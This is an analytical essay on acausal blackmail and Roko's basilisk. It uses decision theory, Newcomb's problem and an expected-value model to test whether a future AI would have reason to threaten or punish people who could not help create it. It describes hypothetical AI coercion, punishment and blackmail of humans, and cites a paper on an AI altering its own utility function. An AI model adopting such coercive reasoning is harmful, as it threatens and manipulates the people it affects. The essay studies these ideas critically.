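# Acausal influence on an entity that will exist whatever you do

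## The question and the ideas it needs

Acausal blackmail is a threat that the target infers by reasoning about the threatener, without receiving a message. The threatener may live in the far future or may never exist. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and depends on the disputed claim that one agent's choice can make a difference to another agent's behaviour even though no chain of causes runs from the first to the second. The best-known example is "Roko's basilisk", a 2010 thought experiment in which a future artificial mind punishes people who knew that someone might build it and did not help.

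Suppose a person (the target) expects others to build such a mind (the entity). She cannot speed up the project with money or skills, and she cannot stop it. She believes that the entity will punish those who refused to help. She can comply, by doing whatever small thing the threat demands, or refuse, and the entity will exist either way. Does her choice still affect what the entity will do, and whether it has any reason to threaten people like her? In an exchange on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, one participant answered that someone who cannot affect the entity's creation cannot affect its incentives either, but that refusing still makes sense. These claims are hard to reconcile, because it is unclear what purpose her refusal serves if nothing she does affects the threat.

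### Roko's post and its reception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, founded the community blog LessWrong. By 2010 he had proposed two ideas. Timeless decision theory was meant to let agents who know enough about each other cooperate in cases where the standard theory would lead them to betray each other. "Coherent extrapolated volition" was his name for a hypothetical procedure by which an AI could pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Roko's basilisk* recounts how, in July 2010, a user called Roko used the first idea to argue against the second.

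Roko argued roughly that an AI pursuing humanity's ideal values would do a great deal of good, so it would want to exist as soon as possible. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later post on the forum, gives the aim as creation both earlier and "in more worlds". The AI cannot go back in time to hurry its builders. But people who lived before it might foresee that it would punish anyone who knew about the risks to human survival and gave less than their whole disposable income to reducing them. That foresight might move them to give. Roko wrote that such an AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who fell short. He thought it would particularly target people who had worked through the argument, since they had the best chance of modelling its reasoning. He granted that this would be unjust, and called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

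Roko meant all this as a reason never to build an AI of that kind. When another user remarked that such threats were more likely to raise a mob against the researchers than to bring them donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, quotes this reply to correct the many retellings in which Roko urges his readers to help build the AI. Those retellings contain a logical error, because "If we build this, it will punish us" does not imply "we should help to build it".

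Yudkowsky answered with an angry comment, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the topic for several years. In the comment he told people not to think about distant blackmailers in detail, because only such detail could give a blackmailer a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone had the necessary detail, and was not sure that he had it himself. He called it obvious that one should accept mutually beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail.

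Yudkowsky did not endorse Roko's argument, though many later accounts say he did. In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that "so far as I know, Roko's Basilisk does not work", and he later added that the thought of Roko's being right had never occurred to him. He explained that he had deleted the post because some unknown variant of the idea might survive the obvious objections, and because no reader stood to gain anything from seeing it. His account deserves some caution because he was describing his own motives years after an episode he regrets, but it fits fairly well with the doubts he voiced in his 2010 comment. In that comment he also wrote that the post might give superintelligent machines more of a motive for blackmail. Readers were therefore right that he was alarmed, but his alarm was about the family of arguments to which Roko's belonged.

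Most commenters rejected Roko's reasoning at once. Their main objection, according to LessWrong, was that an AI which already exists has nothing to gain by punishing people for what they did before, because the punishment uses up resources and cannot alter the past. But the ban left outsiders with little evidence beyond the deletion, and an anonymous editor at the website RationalWiki inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong's members believed the argument. The magazine *Slate* carried a similar story to a wider public in 2014.

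That objection is decisive under the standard theory of rational choice. Roko used a non-standard theory, and whether the objection also holds there depends on what counts as influence under such theories. Two puzzles, both much older than his post, show where the theories differ.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised the first puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give this version in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has already made her prediction and left. Should the agent take both boxes, or only the opaque one?

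An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its effects. Her choice cannot fill or empty a box now, so she gives the opaque box the same chance *b* of being full whichever option she takes. Taking one box is then worth *b* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, in which case she gets $1,000.

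Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by what it is evidence for, and picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. If she takes one box, it is 99% likely to be full. Her expected winnings are therefore $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both, so she takes one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal is functional decision theory (FDT), which descends from the timeless decision theory that Roko used. An FDT agent asks what follows if her decision procedure outputs a given act. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure. If the procedure outputs "one box", the model nearly always does too, and the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can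 be fairly sure that the other shows it too. So the FDT agent also takes one box.

EDT and FDT give the same answer here for different reasons, but they give different answers in a companion puzzle. Imagine that smoking is harmless but that a certain lesion both makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them cancer. An agent who follows EDT in its usual form will not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Some philosophers have refined EDT so that she does smoke, but an agent who follows the refined version also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.) CDT and FDT agents smoke, because smoking is harmless and the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so cancer does not depend on what they decide. CDT counts only the causal effects of an act as influence. FDT also counts influence through anything else that computes or models the agent's decision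 procedure. EDT has no separate notion of influence, and any correlation that remains after the agent has taken account of what she knows can count towards her choice.

None of this is settled. Defenders of taking both boxes reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that one can invent a predictor to reward any foolish rule. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the act she foresees, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. That is a fair reply to the charge that the problem is rigged, but their own theory has a gap, which they admit. A procedure that outputs "one box" on a given input does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 plus 1048 equals 7336. Asking what would follow if it output something else means reasoning about an impossibility, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how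 to do that. According to LessWrong's *Newcomb's Problem*, another entry in the forum's encyclopedia, the most common academic view as of 2016 was still that CDT gets the problem right.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The second puzzle has no predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two identical, deterministic agents who play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each knows that the other is identical. They cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose choice labels the row.

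| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A CDT agent treats her copy's move as already fixed, or at least beyond her control. Suppose the copy cooperates with probability *c*. Her expected payoff is then 2*c* if she cooperates and 3*c* + (1 − *c*) = 2*c* + 1 if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *c* is, so she defects. Her copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

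EDT and FDT agents cooperate and each get 2. Identical deterministic agents in identical positions make the same move, so only two of the table's four cells can occur, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two. The case for cooperating does not require a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an opponent who makes the same move as the agent only 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2.

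In the copy case, the two agents' moves are linked because the same reasoning produces both. The agents may choose at the same moment, neither predicts the other by watching her, and nothing passes between the rooms. There is therefore no temptation to say that an agent changes the past, as there is in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor acted yesterday. An agent has causal influence on something when her act starts a chain of physical causes that makes a difference to it. She has acausal influence on another agent when his behaviour depends on her choice through his prediction of her or through reasoning they share, and not through effects of her act.

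The word "acausal" can mislead, because the two agents may well share a causal history. The predictor may have studied the agent for years, and somebody presumably made the copy. The word rules out only influence through the consequences of the act. Acausal influence also requires more than a coincidental match. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pink calculator in Paris and another that happens to be pink in Tokyo. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

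### Which side of the threat is acausal

Prediction already plays a part in ordinary blackmail. In an example by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a woman could expose a man's indiscretion, though doing so would harm her as well as him. He would be better off paying than letting the secret out, and because she knows this, it is in her interest to threaten him. If she knew he would refuse no matter what, she would leave him alone. Her demand still has to reach him, whereas in acausal blackmail no demand arrives and each party has only a model of the other.

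LessWrong explains the structure of Roko's scenario with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob exists, but she knows his exact source code. She can tell from it that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. If she is certain that Bob will one day exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money.

Two different dependences hold between Alice and Bob, and they are easy to confuse. If Alice keeps her money, and Bob later finds out and punishes her, the punishment is an ordinary causal consequence of her choice, with every step running forward in time. A CDT agent in Alice's place would count it among the effects of keeping the money, like any other penalty. So the *Slate* article was wrong to suggest that the scenario can trouble only people who accept unusual decision theories. Which theory Bob follows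 matters far more.

Bob's influence on Alice before he exists is acausal, because he cannot send her anything. She acts on a model of him that she built without his help, so his way of deciding can affect her conduct only if the model is accurate. Alice is in the position of Newcomb's predictor, and Bob is in the position of the person choosing between the boxes. By the time he chooses, Alice has either left the money or kept it, just as the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty. If Bob follows CDT, he reasons, like the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, that her decision is already made and punishing her would only leave him worse off, so he does not punish her. Alice has read his code and knows this, so she keeps her money. The threat can work only if Bob sees his choice as bearing on her prediction, as an FDT agent would, or if he is updateless, meaning that he follows the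 policy that was best before he made his observations.

The comparison is weakest on predictive accuracy, which it depends on. Newcomb's predictor is right 99 times in 100, and in LessWrong's version it has played 67 times without an error. A person speculating about a mind that nobody has built has no source code to read and no record of successful predictions. In his 2014 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of such blackmail even by trying. He also saw a difficulty for the entity, which would do best if people believed the threat and it used no resources carrying it out. If a target can't tell a real punisher from a bluffer, the entity has no reason to carry out the threat.

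Alice also has money that Bob can use, and whether he gets it depends on her. The target in the opening case has nothing to offer that would make the entity's existence any more likely.

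## The argument that no power over creation means no power over the threat

It seems strange to threaten someone who has nothing to offer, and in early 2026 a participant in the LessWrong discussion developed this idea into an argument. If the argument works, it protects people like the target even from an entity that reasons in the unusual ways acausal blackmail requires.

### The exchange

The person who opened the discussion had asked for a single, reasonably clear reason not to worry about acausal blackmail. The reason had to hold even for someone who had thought about the subject at length. The questioner knew the usual answers, such as committing in advance never to give in, and found them inconclusive.

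One participant (the respondent) began with the popular version of the worry, which concerns human builders. Somebody else might build a mind that punishes everyone who did not contribute, so each person has a reason to contribute in case the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but people get into it only if they have first agreed that any such mind will punish non-contributors, and the respondent thought it would be very hard to get everyone to aim for that.

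The questioner replied that this missed the real concern, which was that a future mind would want people living now to hasten its creation or, more likely, to make its existence as probable as possible, and that people can predict this. The respondent answered that such a preference does not imply blackmail. The respondent also saw no essential role for acausal influence, since a mind that exists can look back at who helped.

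The respondent then considered an entity that nobody ever builds, which matters only as a possibility people reason about. Worrying about it resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should act as if God exists because the possible reward is far greater than what one gives up. There are too many possible entities, with too many different demands, for any one of them to deserve much weight. The respondent expected that a person who managed to consider them all would have no reason to change her behaviour.

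The questioner saw two differences from the wager. First, people probably would build this entity. Second, the wager is easy to reverse by imagining a god who punishes believers, but a mind that wanted not to exist would be much less likely, because existing helps a mind achieve almost any goal. The respondent replied that if people are going to build the entity, its existence is far more pressing than any acausal blackmail.

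The questioner then argued more narrowly that they probably could not prevent the entity's creation but had "some ability to influence" whether it would have an acausal incentive to do harm, if it had one at all. The respondent answered that someone who cannot affect the entity's creation cannot affect its posited acausal incentives either, because the two are "one and the same". The respondent added that refusing still made sense. The questioner objected that even an entity likely to exist might want to exist in more worlds.

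The answer does not fully address the claim, because the questioner had written "prevent" and the respondent wrote "affect". Someone who cannot prevent the entity's creation may still change the chance that it happens. The answer therefore applies only to someone whose choice makes no difference at all to that chance. The target in the opening case is such a person by stipulation, but the questioner had not claimed to be one.

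### The premises

As it stands, the respondent's sentence is a conclusion with one premise. It follows if three more premises, numbered 1, 2 and 4 here, are true:

1. The entity adopts a policy of punishing people who refuse only if the policy gains it something.
2. The only thing it could gain in this way is a higher chance of creation.
3. The target's choice makes no difference to the entity's chance of creation.
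4. The entity judges the target's power over its creation correctly.
5. Therefore the entity has no incentive to threaten her, whether she would comply or refuse.

Premise 1 restricts the argument to an incentive-driven entity, which punishes only if a policy of punishing benefits it. The argument therefore doesn't cover a committed entity, which punishes refusers regardless. Premise 2 comes more or less from the questioner, who had named the wish to exist as the entity's motive, and the word "posited" suggests that the respondent was arguing on the questioner's terms. But the questioner had also mentioned a wish for earlier creation, which is a different benefit.

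Premise 4 is easy to overlook because the discussion was about what the target can do, but a threatener acts on what he believes about his victim. A robber who wrongly thinks a clerk can open the safe has as much reason to threaten her as if she could. So a target who knows she is powerless is safe only if the entity knows it too.

There is some reason to expect that the entity would exempt people who could not have helped. As the respondent pointed out, once it exists it can look back at the record, and it may have better evidence than the target ever had about what difference she could have made. Exempting such people would also save it trouble, as long as this did not weaken its threat against everyone else.

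The premises imply the conclusion in step 5, that the entity has no incentive to threaten the person. This is stronger than the respondent's own wording, which says only that she "can't affect" the incentive. An anxious reader could well take that to mean that the incentive exists and she can't change it.

The argument also differs from the main objection of 2010, that an existing entity gains nothing by punishing past choices. That objection applies to everyone the entity might threaten, including people who could do a lot to help create it, but only if the entity reasons causally. The 2026 argument is limited to people who have no power over the entity's creation, but it holds even if the entity follows FDT or is updateless.

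### What a policy of punishing would gain

Neither participant offered a formula. The following model is a reconstruction, meant to show which quantities the argument depends on.

Suppose the entity comes into existence with probability *p* if the target refuses and *p* + *d* if she complies. It gains *V* from existing and loses *k* from punishing her, in the same units. She complies with probability *q* if its policy is to punish refusers and *q*₀ if its policy is never to punish. The probability *q*₀ may be above zero because people sometimes help a project for reasons of their own.

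Under the policy of punishing, the entity's chance of existing is (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(*p* + *d*), which simplifies to *p* + *qd*. It has to punish only if she refuses and it exists anyway, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)*p*. The policy is therefore worth

(*p* + *qd*)*V* − (1 − *q*)*pk*.

Under the policy of never punishing, its chance of existing is *p* + *q*₀*d* and it has no punishment to pay for, so that policy is worth (*p* + *q*₀*d*)*V*. The gain from punishing, *G*, is the difference between the two:

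*G* = (*q* − *q*₀)*dV* − (1 − *q*)*pk*.

The first term, the benefit of the threat, is the product of the extra compliance the threat brings about, the effect of that compliance on the chance of creation, and the value of existing. The second term is the expected loss from carrying out the threat when it fails. An incentive-driven entity will adopt the policy only if *G* is above zero.

The values *V* = 1,000, *k* = 1, *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2 and *q*₀ = 0 are invented for this example, and nobody has a way of measuring the real ones. If *d* = 0, the first term is zero and *G* = −0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, so the entity would be committing itself to a cost and gaining nothing. If compliance raises the chance of creation by one percentage point (*d* = 0.01), the first term is 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 2, and *G* = +1.6. The policy breaks even at *d* = 0.002, where the benefit and the cost are both 0.4.

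The formula makes assumptions that favour the threat. It values each policy as if the entity did not yet take its own existence for granted. An entity that follows CDT and already exists would drop the first term, because the target has already made her choice, and would count only the loss *k*. The formula also lets the target's behaviour depend on the entity's actual policy, although she has to work out that policy herself. So if *G* is negative even under these assumptions, the threat fails.

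The idea of weighing a threat's cost by its chance of failure has come up before. One example in *semi open thread blackmail*, a discussion of the boundaries of blackmail, is a man who commits himself to painting a car green, at a massive loss, unless someone pays him an extra £10. A commenter proposed that, assuming an even chance of success, a threat looks merely stupid unless the blackmailer's loss if it fails is comparable to, and somewhat less than, the victim's loss from giving in. If painting the car cost the man £1,000, he would need to be more than 99% sure of getting his £10 before the threat was worth making.

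The chance *p* that the entity will exist anyway appears only in the entity's expected loss from the threat. As *p* rises, the entity can expect to lose more on failed threats, and help can do less to raise the chance of creation, since the increase *d* cannot exceed 1 − *p*. A high chance of creation anyway is therefore a reason against making a threat aimed at creation.

Premise 4 also has a place in the model, because the *d* in the entity's calculation is its own estimate. Suppose the true value is zero but the entity thinks there is a one in five chance that *d* is 0.01. Its average estimate is then 0.002, which is the break-even point. If it thought the chance was any higher, an incentive-driven entity would make the mistake of threatening a person who could do nothing for it.

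### Whether power over creation and power over the incentive are the same

If the two were the same, the entity would have an incentive to threaten the target whenever she could affect its creation, and only then. The "only then" part is correct, because when *d* = 0 the benefit is zero and no value of *q* can make *G* positive. The "whenever" part is wrong, because the benefit is also zero when *q* = *q*₀, that is, when a threat does not change the chance that she complies. With the same values of *V*, *k* and *p* as before, *G* has the following values.

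| | Threats move her (*q* = 0.2, *q*₀ = 0) | Threats do not move her (*q* = *q*₀ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **She cannot affect creation (*d* = 0)** | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| **She can affect creation (*d* = 0.01)** | +1.6 | −0.5 |

The bottom right-hand cell is a counterexample to the claim of identity. A target in that cell could make the entity more likely to exist, yet the entity has no reason to threaten her. The same holds for ordinary blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who leaves an FDT agent alone because he foresees that she would not pay, even though she is able to.

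The threat can fail to be worth making even if it sometimes works. With *d* = 0.01 and *q*₀ = 0, the policy leaves the entity worse off whenever *q* is below about 0.048, which means the threat works on fewer than about one such person in 21. Someone can also have *q* = *q*₀ without being brave, because they have never heard of the threat, cannot tell a real punisher from a bluffer, or are enthusiastic enough that they would have helped anyway.

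In the model's terms, the questioner and the respondent were talking about different quantities. The respondent meant *d*. The questioner's "ability to influence" the incentive makes most sense as a claim about *q*, and that claim is true when *d* is above zero. This influence may not work as the questioner hoped, though. Elsewhere in the discussion, the questioner expected that doing what the entity wants would make punishment less likely. This is right if the policy is already in place, since it punishes only refusers. But being ready to comply raises *q*, and a high *q* makes the policy worth adopting. A person with some power over creation who is ready to comply therefore increases the entity's incentive to adopt the policy.

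Where *d* is exactly zero, very little of this influence remains. If *q*₀ stays at zero, the target can move *G* only between −0.5, if she would never comply, and 0, if a threat would always make her comply. At 0, the entity loses nothing by threatening her, so it would be indifferent between threatening her and leaving her alone, and any small extra motive could decide which it does. For any target who would not always comply, the threat is a net loss to the entity, and the respondent's conclusion holds.

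### No influence and very little influence

The respondent's conclusion depends on *d* being zero and not just small. In general the policy breaks even when

*d* = (1 − *q*)*pk* / ((*q* − *q*₀)*V*),

so the break-even point falls in proportion as the entity values its existence more highly relative to the cost of punishing. In the example *V*/*k* was 1,000. If it is a billion, and the other values stay the same, break-even falls from *d* = 0.002 to *d* = 0.000000002, or one chance in 500 million. Few people could be sure that their influence on a large undertaking is smaller than that.

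In another branch of the same discussion, a different participant argued that if the questioner could only perturb the entity slightly, it had no reason to threaten the questioner. The questioner replied that it probably cares about tiny differences in its chance of controlling the future of an entire universe. The questioner is right on the arithmetic. An entity with that much at stake, and that needs so few resources to punish someone, could have an incentive to threaten a person whose influence is negligible by any ordinary standard. Having to find out who refused changes little. If investigating each person takes ten times the resources of punishing her, and the entity investigates compliers and refusers alike, the break-even point rises only to about one chance in 37 million.

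The participant had a reply that is harder to dismiss. Making one future mind more likely makes others less likely, and if the first cares about tiny differences, so do its rivals. A rival would have the same kind of reason to punish people who complied with the first mind. The questioner thought that the possible minds might agree to act as one, and that a mind that punishes people who refuse was in any case more likely than one that punishes people who comply. Neither suggestion is absurd, but both are guesses, and a case for complying that depends on them is much weaker than the formula alone makes it look.

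A related difficulty is that the model assumes *d* is positive, meaning that compliance helps. At the scale of one in 500 million, the target would hardly know whether her contribution brings the entity closer or gets in its way, perhaps by drawing effort to a project that fails. Suppose that an act would change the chance of creation by some amount, and that it is 51% likely to raise the chance and 49% likely to lower it. Her expected influence is then only a fiftieth of that amount. To reach the break-even point of 0.000000002, the act would have to move the chance by 0.0000001, or one in ten million. The entity might know better which acts help, but the threat works only through her own reasoning, so it can't steer her towards helping if she can't tell what would help.

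An entity so responsive to small chances would be vulnerable to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Someone threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over some resources. The victim is almost certain the threat is empty, but the stakes are so large that her expected loss from refusing exceeds what the mugger demands. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of a machine that wants only to maximise paperclips. A stranger claims to control the whole universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale. A probability of 10⁻¹² that the threat is credible could be enough to make the machine comply. According to the paper, such a machine might want to change its own utility function, the measure of what it values, so that muggers could no longer exploit it.

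The blackmailing entity resembles that machine. The target can change its chance of creation by one in 500 million, which is 2,000 times larger than 10⁻¹², so an entity that anyone can mug at odds of 10⁻¹² would certainly respond to her influence. If it had made itself immune to muggers, it might also have come to ignore her, though some ways of becoming immune would leave its concern for its own creation untouched. A very large *V*/*k* is therefore a substantive assumption about the entity's values, and does not follow merely from its power or intelligence.

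### Demands for something other than creation

Premise 2 fails whenever the entity wants something from the target besides a higher chance of existing. Let *B* be the value to the entity of her compliance in a world where it exists. If her choice has no effect on whether it exists, the gain from a policy of punishing becomes

*G* = *p*((*q* − *q*₀)*B* − (1 − *q*)*k*).

The probability *p* now multiplies the benefit as well as the loss, so it no longer affects whether the policy is worthwhile. With *q* = 0.2, *q*₀ = 0 and *k* = 1, the policy is worthwhile if *B* is greater than 4, whether the entity has a 1% chance of existing or is certain to exist.

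An entity might, for example, demand to be created sooner, as in Roko's original scenario. Suppose that somebody will eventually build the entity whatever the target does, but that her help would bring the date forward. She cannot affect whether it exists, only when. If each extra year is worth 10 to the entity, a threat is worth making once her help would save about five months, but if a year is worth a billion, an eighth of a second is enough. The target in the opening case is also safe from this version, but only because she cannot speed up the project. Someone who knew only that the entity would eventually exist would not have that protection.

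The gap in the argument is even clearer when the threatener demands resources. In LessWrong's example, Alice considers leaving money for Bob, but the money would not bring him into existence. The threat is stronger because Bob will exist whatever she does, since a punisher who may never exist is easier to ignore. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has access to an artificial agent's original source code and can release a damaging virus to extract a payment. He releases it only if he becomes confident that the agent will pay. The agent cannot affect whether he exists, and his incentive depends entirely on the money and on how the agent would respond.

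The entity might instead want obedience once it exists. In that case an acausal threat adds less than it seems to, because an entity able to punish people could also make an ordinary demand backed by an ordinary threat. If that would secure the target's obedience anyway, *q*₀ is already close to *q* and the acausal threat would add little compliance.

The entity might also punish her to make other people obey. The benefit would then come from the punishment itself, not from anything she does beforehand. If the entity lost 1 unit of value with each punishment and gained 1.5 from onlookers' obedience, it would gain from every refusal, and a reputation for being unmoved by threats would not protect her. Even an entity that follows CDT could reason this way, since the obedience would come after the punishment and be caused by it. But punishing her would be a poor way to influence onlookers. They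 would see the entity punish someone for disobeying an order it never sent, and they could learn more about how it would treat them from how it treats people who disobey orders it did send.

Whether fixed existence protects the target in the opening case therefore depends on the "small thing" demanded of her. If the entity would value it only for making creation more likely, it is worth nothing, because she cannot do that. If it is money or a service that the entity could use, fixed existence does not protect her. It would then matter whether the thing is worth enough to cover the cost of punishing the people who refuse. At the compliance rate used here, it would have to be worth more than four times the cost of punishing one of them.

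## What a fixed existence does and does not rule out

An entity that wants only to exist has no reason to threaten a target who cannot help it exist. But anyone who accepts acausal influence has to accept that a target can have such influence on an entity that will exist whatever she does. The entity's fixed existence therefore does not by itself protect her from demands for money or obedience. A follower of CDT denies that she has acausal influence, whether or not the entity's existence is fixed.

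### Four meanings of "fixed"

The broader conclusion is appealing partly because of the word "fixed". People call a fact fixed because it is past, known, determined by present conditions, or independent of what they choose.

The entity has not been built yet, so its existence is not in the past. The target's choice will be in the past by the time the entity acts. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is already in the past when the agent chooses, but defenders of CDT and its rivals disagree about whether that puts it beyond her influence, so the timing alone can't settle the question.

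The target may know, or be nearly certain, that the entity will exist. Knowing a fact does not rule out having influence over it. A tenant can be certain that she will pay her rent tomorrow because she knows what she will decide, and it is still up to her whether she pays.

Present conditions determine a future event if, given the laws of nature, they are enough to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) contrasts a determined future with one that is merely "determinate", meaning that there is already a fact about what will happen. It may be true today that a woman will visit her parents tomorrow, and her decision tomorrow may be what makes it true. Even in a fully deterministic world, present conditions determine what people do through their choices. For example, they determine that the tenant pays by determining that she decides to pay. Determination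 also doesn't set the past apart from the future. Mellor (1987) points out in *Fixed past, unfixed future* that, on Newton's theory of gravitation, a planet's later positions determine where it is now just as much as its earlier positions do.

The entity's existence is independent of the target's choice if the entity is equally likely to exist whether she complies or refuses. In the model of the entity's incentive, this is the assumption that *d* = 0. A fact can be independent of her choice without being past, known or determined. For example, whether a particular radium atom decays next year is none of these, but it is still independent of whether she complies.

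Only independence directly rules out the target's influence, and only over the thing that is independent. A parking inspector will be on duty tomorrow wherever a driver leaves her car, but whether he gives her a ticket depends on where she leaves it. Similarly, suppose the entity is certain to exist and will punish nine in ten of those who refuse and nobody who complies. Refusing then leaves the entity's chance of existing at 100% but raises the target's chance of punishment from 0 to 90%.

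That influence would be causal, because the entity would be reacting to what she did. Her influence might also be acausal, if the entity chooses its policy by working out how people like her would respond to it. The assumption that *d* = 0 doesn't rule out either kind of influence.

### Copies and predictors that exist anyway

The standard examples of acausal influence all involve someone who exists whatever the agent chooses. The copy in the prisoner's dilemma is already in the other room, and Newcomb's predictor has come and gone. Followers of EDT and FDT agree that the agent's choice has no bearing on whether either of them exists. They still hold that the copy's move and the predictor's forecast depend on that choice, and so they cooperate and take one box. If fixed existence ruled out acausal influence, it would rule it out in the very cases that persuade people to believe in it. (Cases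 in which a predictor creates someone only after foreseeing how that person will act are a separate matter.)

Suppose an agent and her copy are identical deterministic programs in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, even if the computers running them are light-years apart. The agent could not make the two boards differ, even if someone offered her ten million dollars to do it. She has no say in whether her copy exists, but she can determine what is on the copy's board by deciding what to write on her own.

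MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the disagreement about such cases to what one imagines changing. The agent and her twin run the same source code, which a computer has to compile, or translate into a working program, before either can act. If one imagines altering the compiled program on the agent's machine alone, her twin's move stays the same and she does better by defecting. If one imagines altering how the code compiles everywhere, the twin's move changes along with hers and she does better by cooperating.

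A follower of CDT considers what would happen if the alteration were made to one machine, while a follower of FDT considers what would happen if it were made everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly describe FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a rule for acting rather than a single act, and counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. Both ways of modelling the problem assume that the twin exists, so the theories cannot be disagreeing about whether it does.

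### Why a follower of CDT denies the influence

CDT has a strong case here. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever is in it, the friend hopes she will take both boxes, because that gets her $1,000 more. The agent knows this without asking, and it would be strange for her to reject advice she knows a better-informed friend would give.

The usual way to judge what would have happened otherwise also favours CDT. In Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one imagines a world that matches ours until the act and then lets events run on from there. The box has the same contents in that world as in ours, so a person who took one box and found $1 million in it would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

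CDT can explain why people who take one box end up richer. Before the prediction, an agent who follows CDT would gladly become someone who takes one box, because that change would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. After the prediction, changing herself can no longer have that effect. She can therefore accept that being someone who takes one box makes people richer, while denying that her present choice influences the past.

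The case for defecting against a copy is similar. Soares and Fallenstein, who reject CDT, concede that a programmer who could alter one of the two agents after the copying, but before they acted, should make it defect. The alteration would not affect the other agent. Under CDT, an agent evaluates its own choice as if it were such an alteration, considering what the act would cause while setting aside its connection to whatever produced it.

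But an agent deciding what to do is not a programmer intervening from outside, and treating her as one gives some odd figures. Suppose each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for herself, and the agent is 99% sure that her copy will take the $1,000. Under CDT, cooperating is worth $10,000 on average and defecting is worth $11,000. Yet she knows that she will receive $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so she has no reason to expect either of CDT's amounts. This objection seems decisive for exact copies. It has less force when the predictor is only fairly reliable and nobody knows how she makes her forecasts, and taking both boxes in that situation does not look foolish.

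The entity's fixed existence makes no difference to the dispute over acausal influence, whoever is right. A follower of causal decision theory would deny that she had acausal influence on the entity whether or not its existence depended on her. She would also count its reaction to her act as an effect of that act, so even she would not conclude from the entity's fixed existence that nothing she does affects its behavior.

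### A correlation without influence

Accepting acausal influence does not mean treating every correlation as influence. Soares and Fallenstein show the difference with a problem they call evidential blackmail.

An artificial agent trades on the stock market. It has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. He finds out whether there is a scandal. He then writes to the agent, asking for $100 million, in only two cases: if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. In the message, he explains this rule but does not reveal which case holds.

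An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, the researcher must have foreseen this, so there is no scandal and it loses only the $100 million. If it refuses, he must have foreseen the refusal, so there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying would be better news by $50 million, so it pays.

This is a mistake, because the scandal does not depend on what the agent does. No model of the agent played a part in whatever the company's head did or didn't do. The researcher does have such a model, but he uses it only to decide whether to write the post. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor uses her forecast to decide what to put in the box, so the forecast affects how much money it contains.

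Suppose this situation arises 1,000 times, with scandals at the expected rate. An agent that always pays gets 996 messages and pays $100 million each time. It also suffers four scandals, and the researcher does not write to it about those. An agent that always refuses suffers four scandals too, and gets a message each time one occurs. Averaged over the 1,000 occasions, the agent that pays loses $100.2 million and the agent that refuses loses $0.6 million. Paying does not reduce the number of scandals, and only ensures that the messages arrive when there is no scandal.

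Some defenders of EDT argue that such misleading correlations disappear once an agent knows itself well enough. In the smoking lesion puzzle, a woman who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Soares and Fallenstein think this defence fails against evidential blackmail, and they seem to be right. The correlation comes from the researcher's rule for when to send the message, so it remains however well the agent understands its own motives. An agent could avoid the mistake by using EDT to choose a policy before any message arrives, because at that stage a policy of paying is no evidence about the scandal. This would be an updateless form of EDT.

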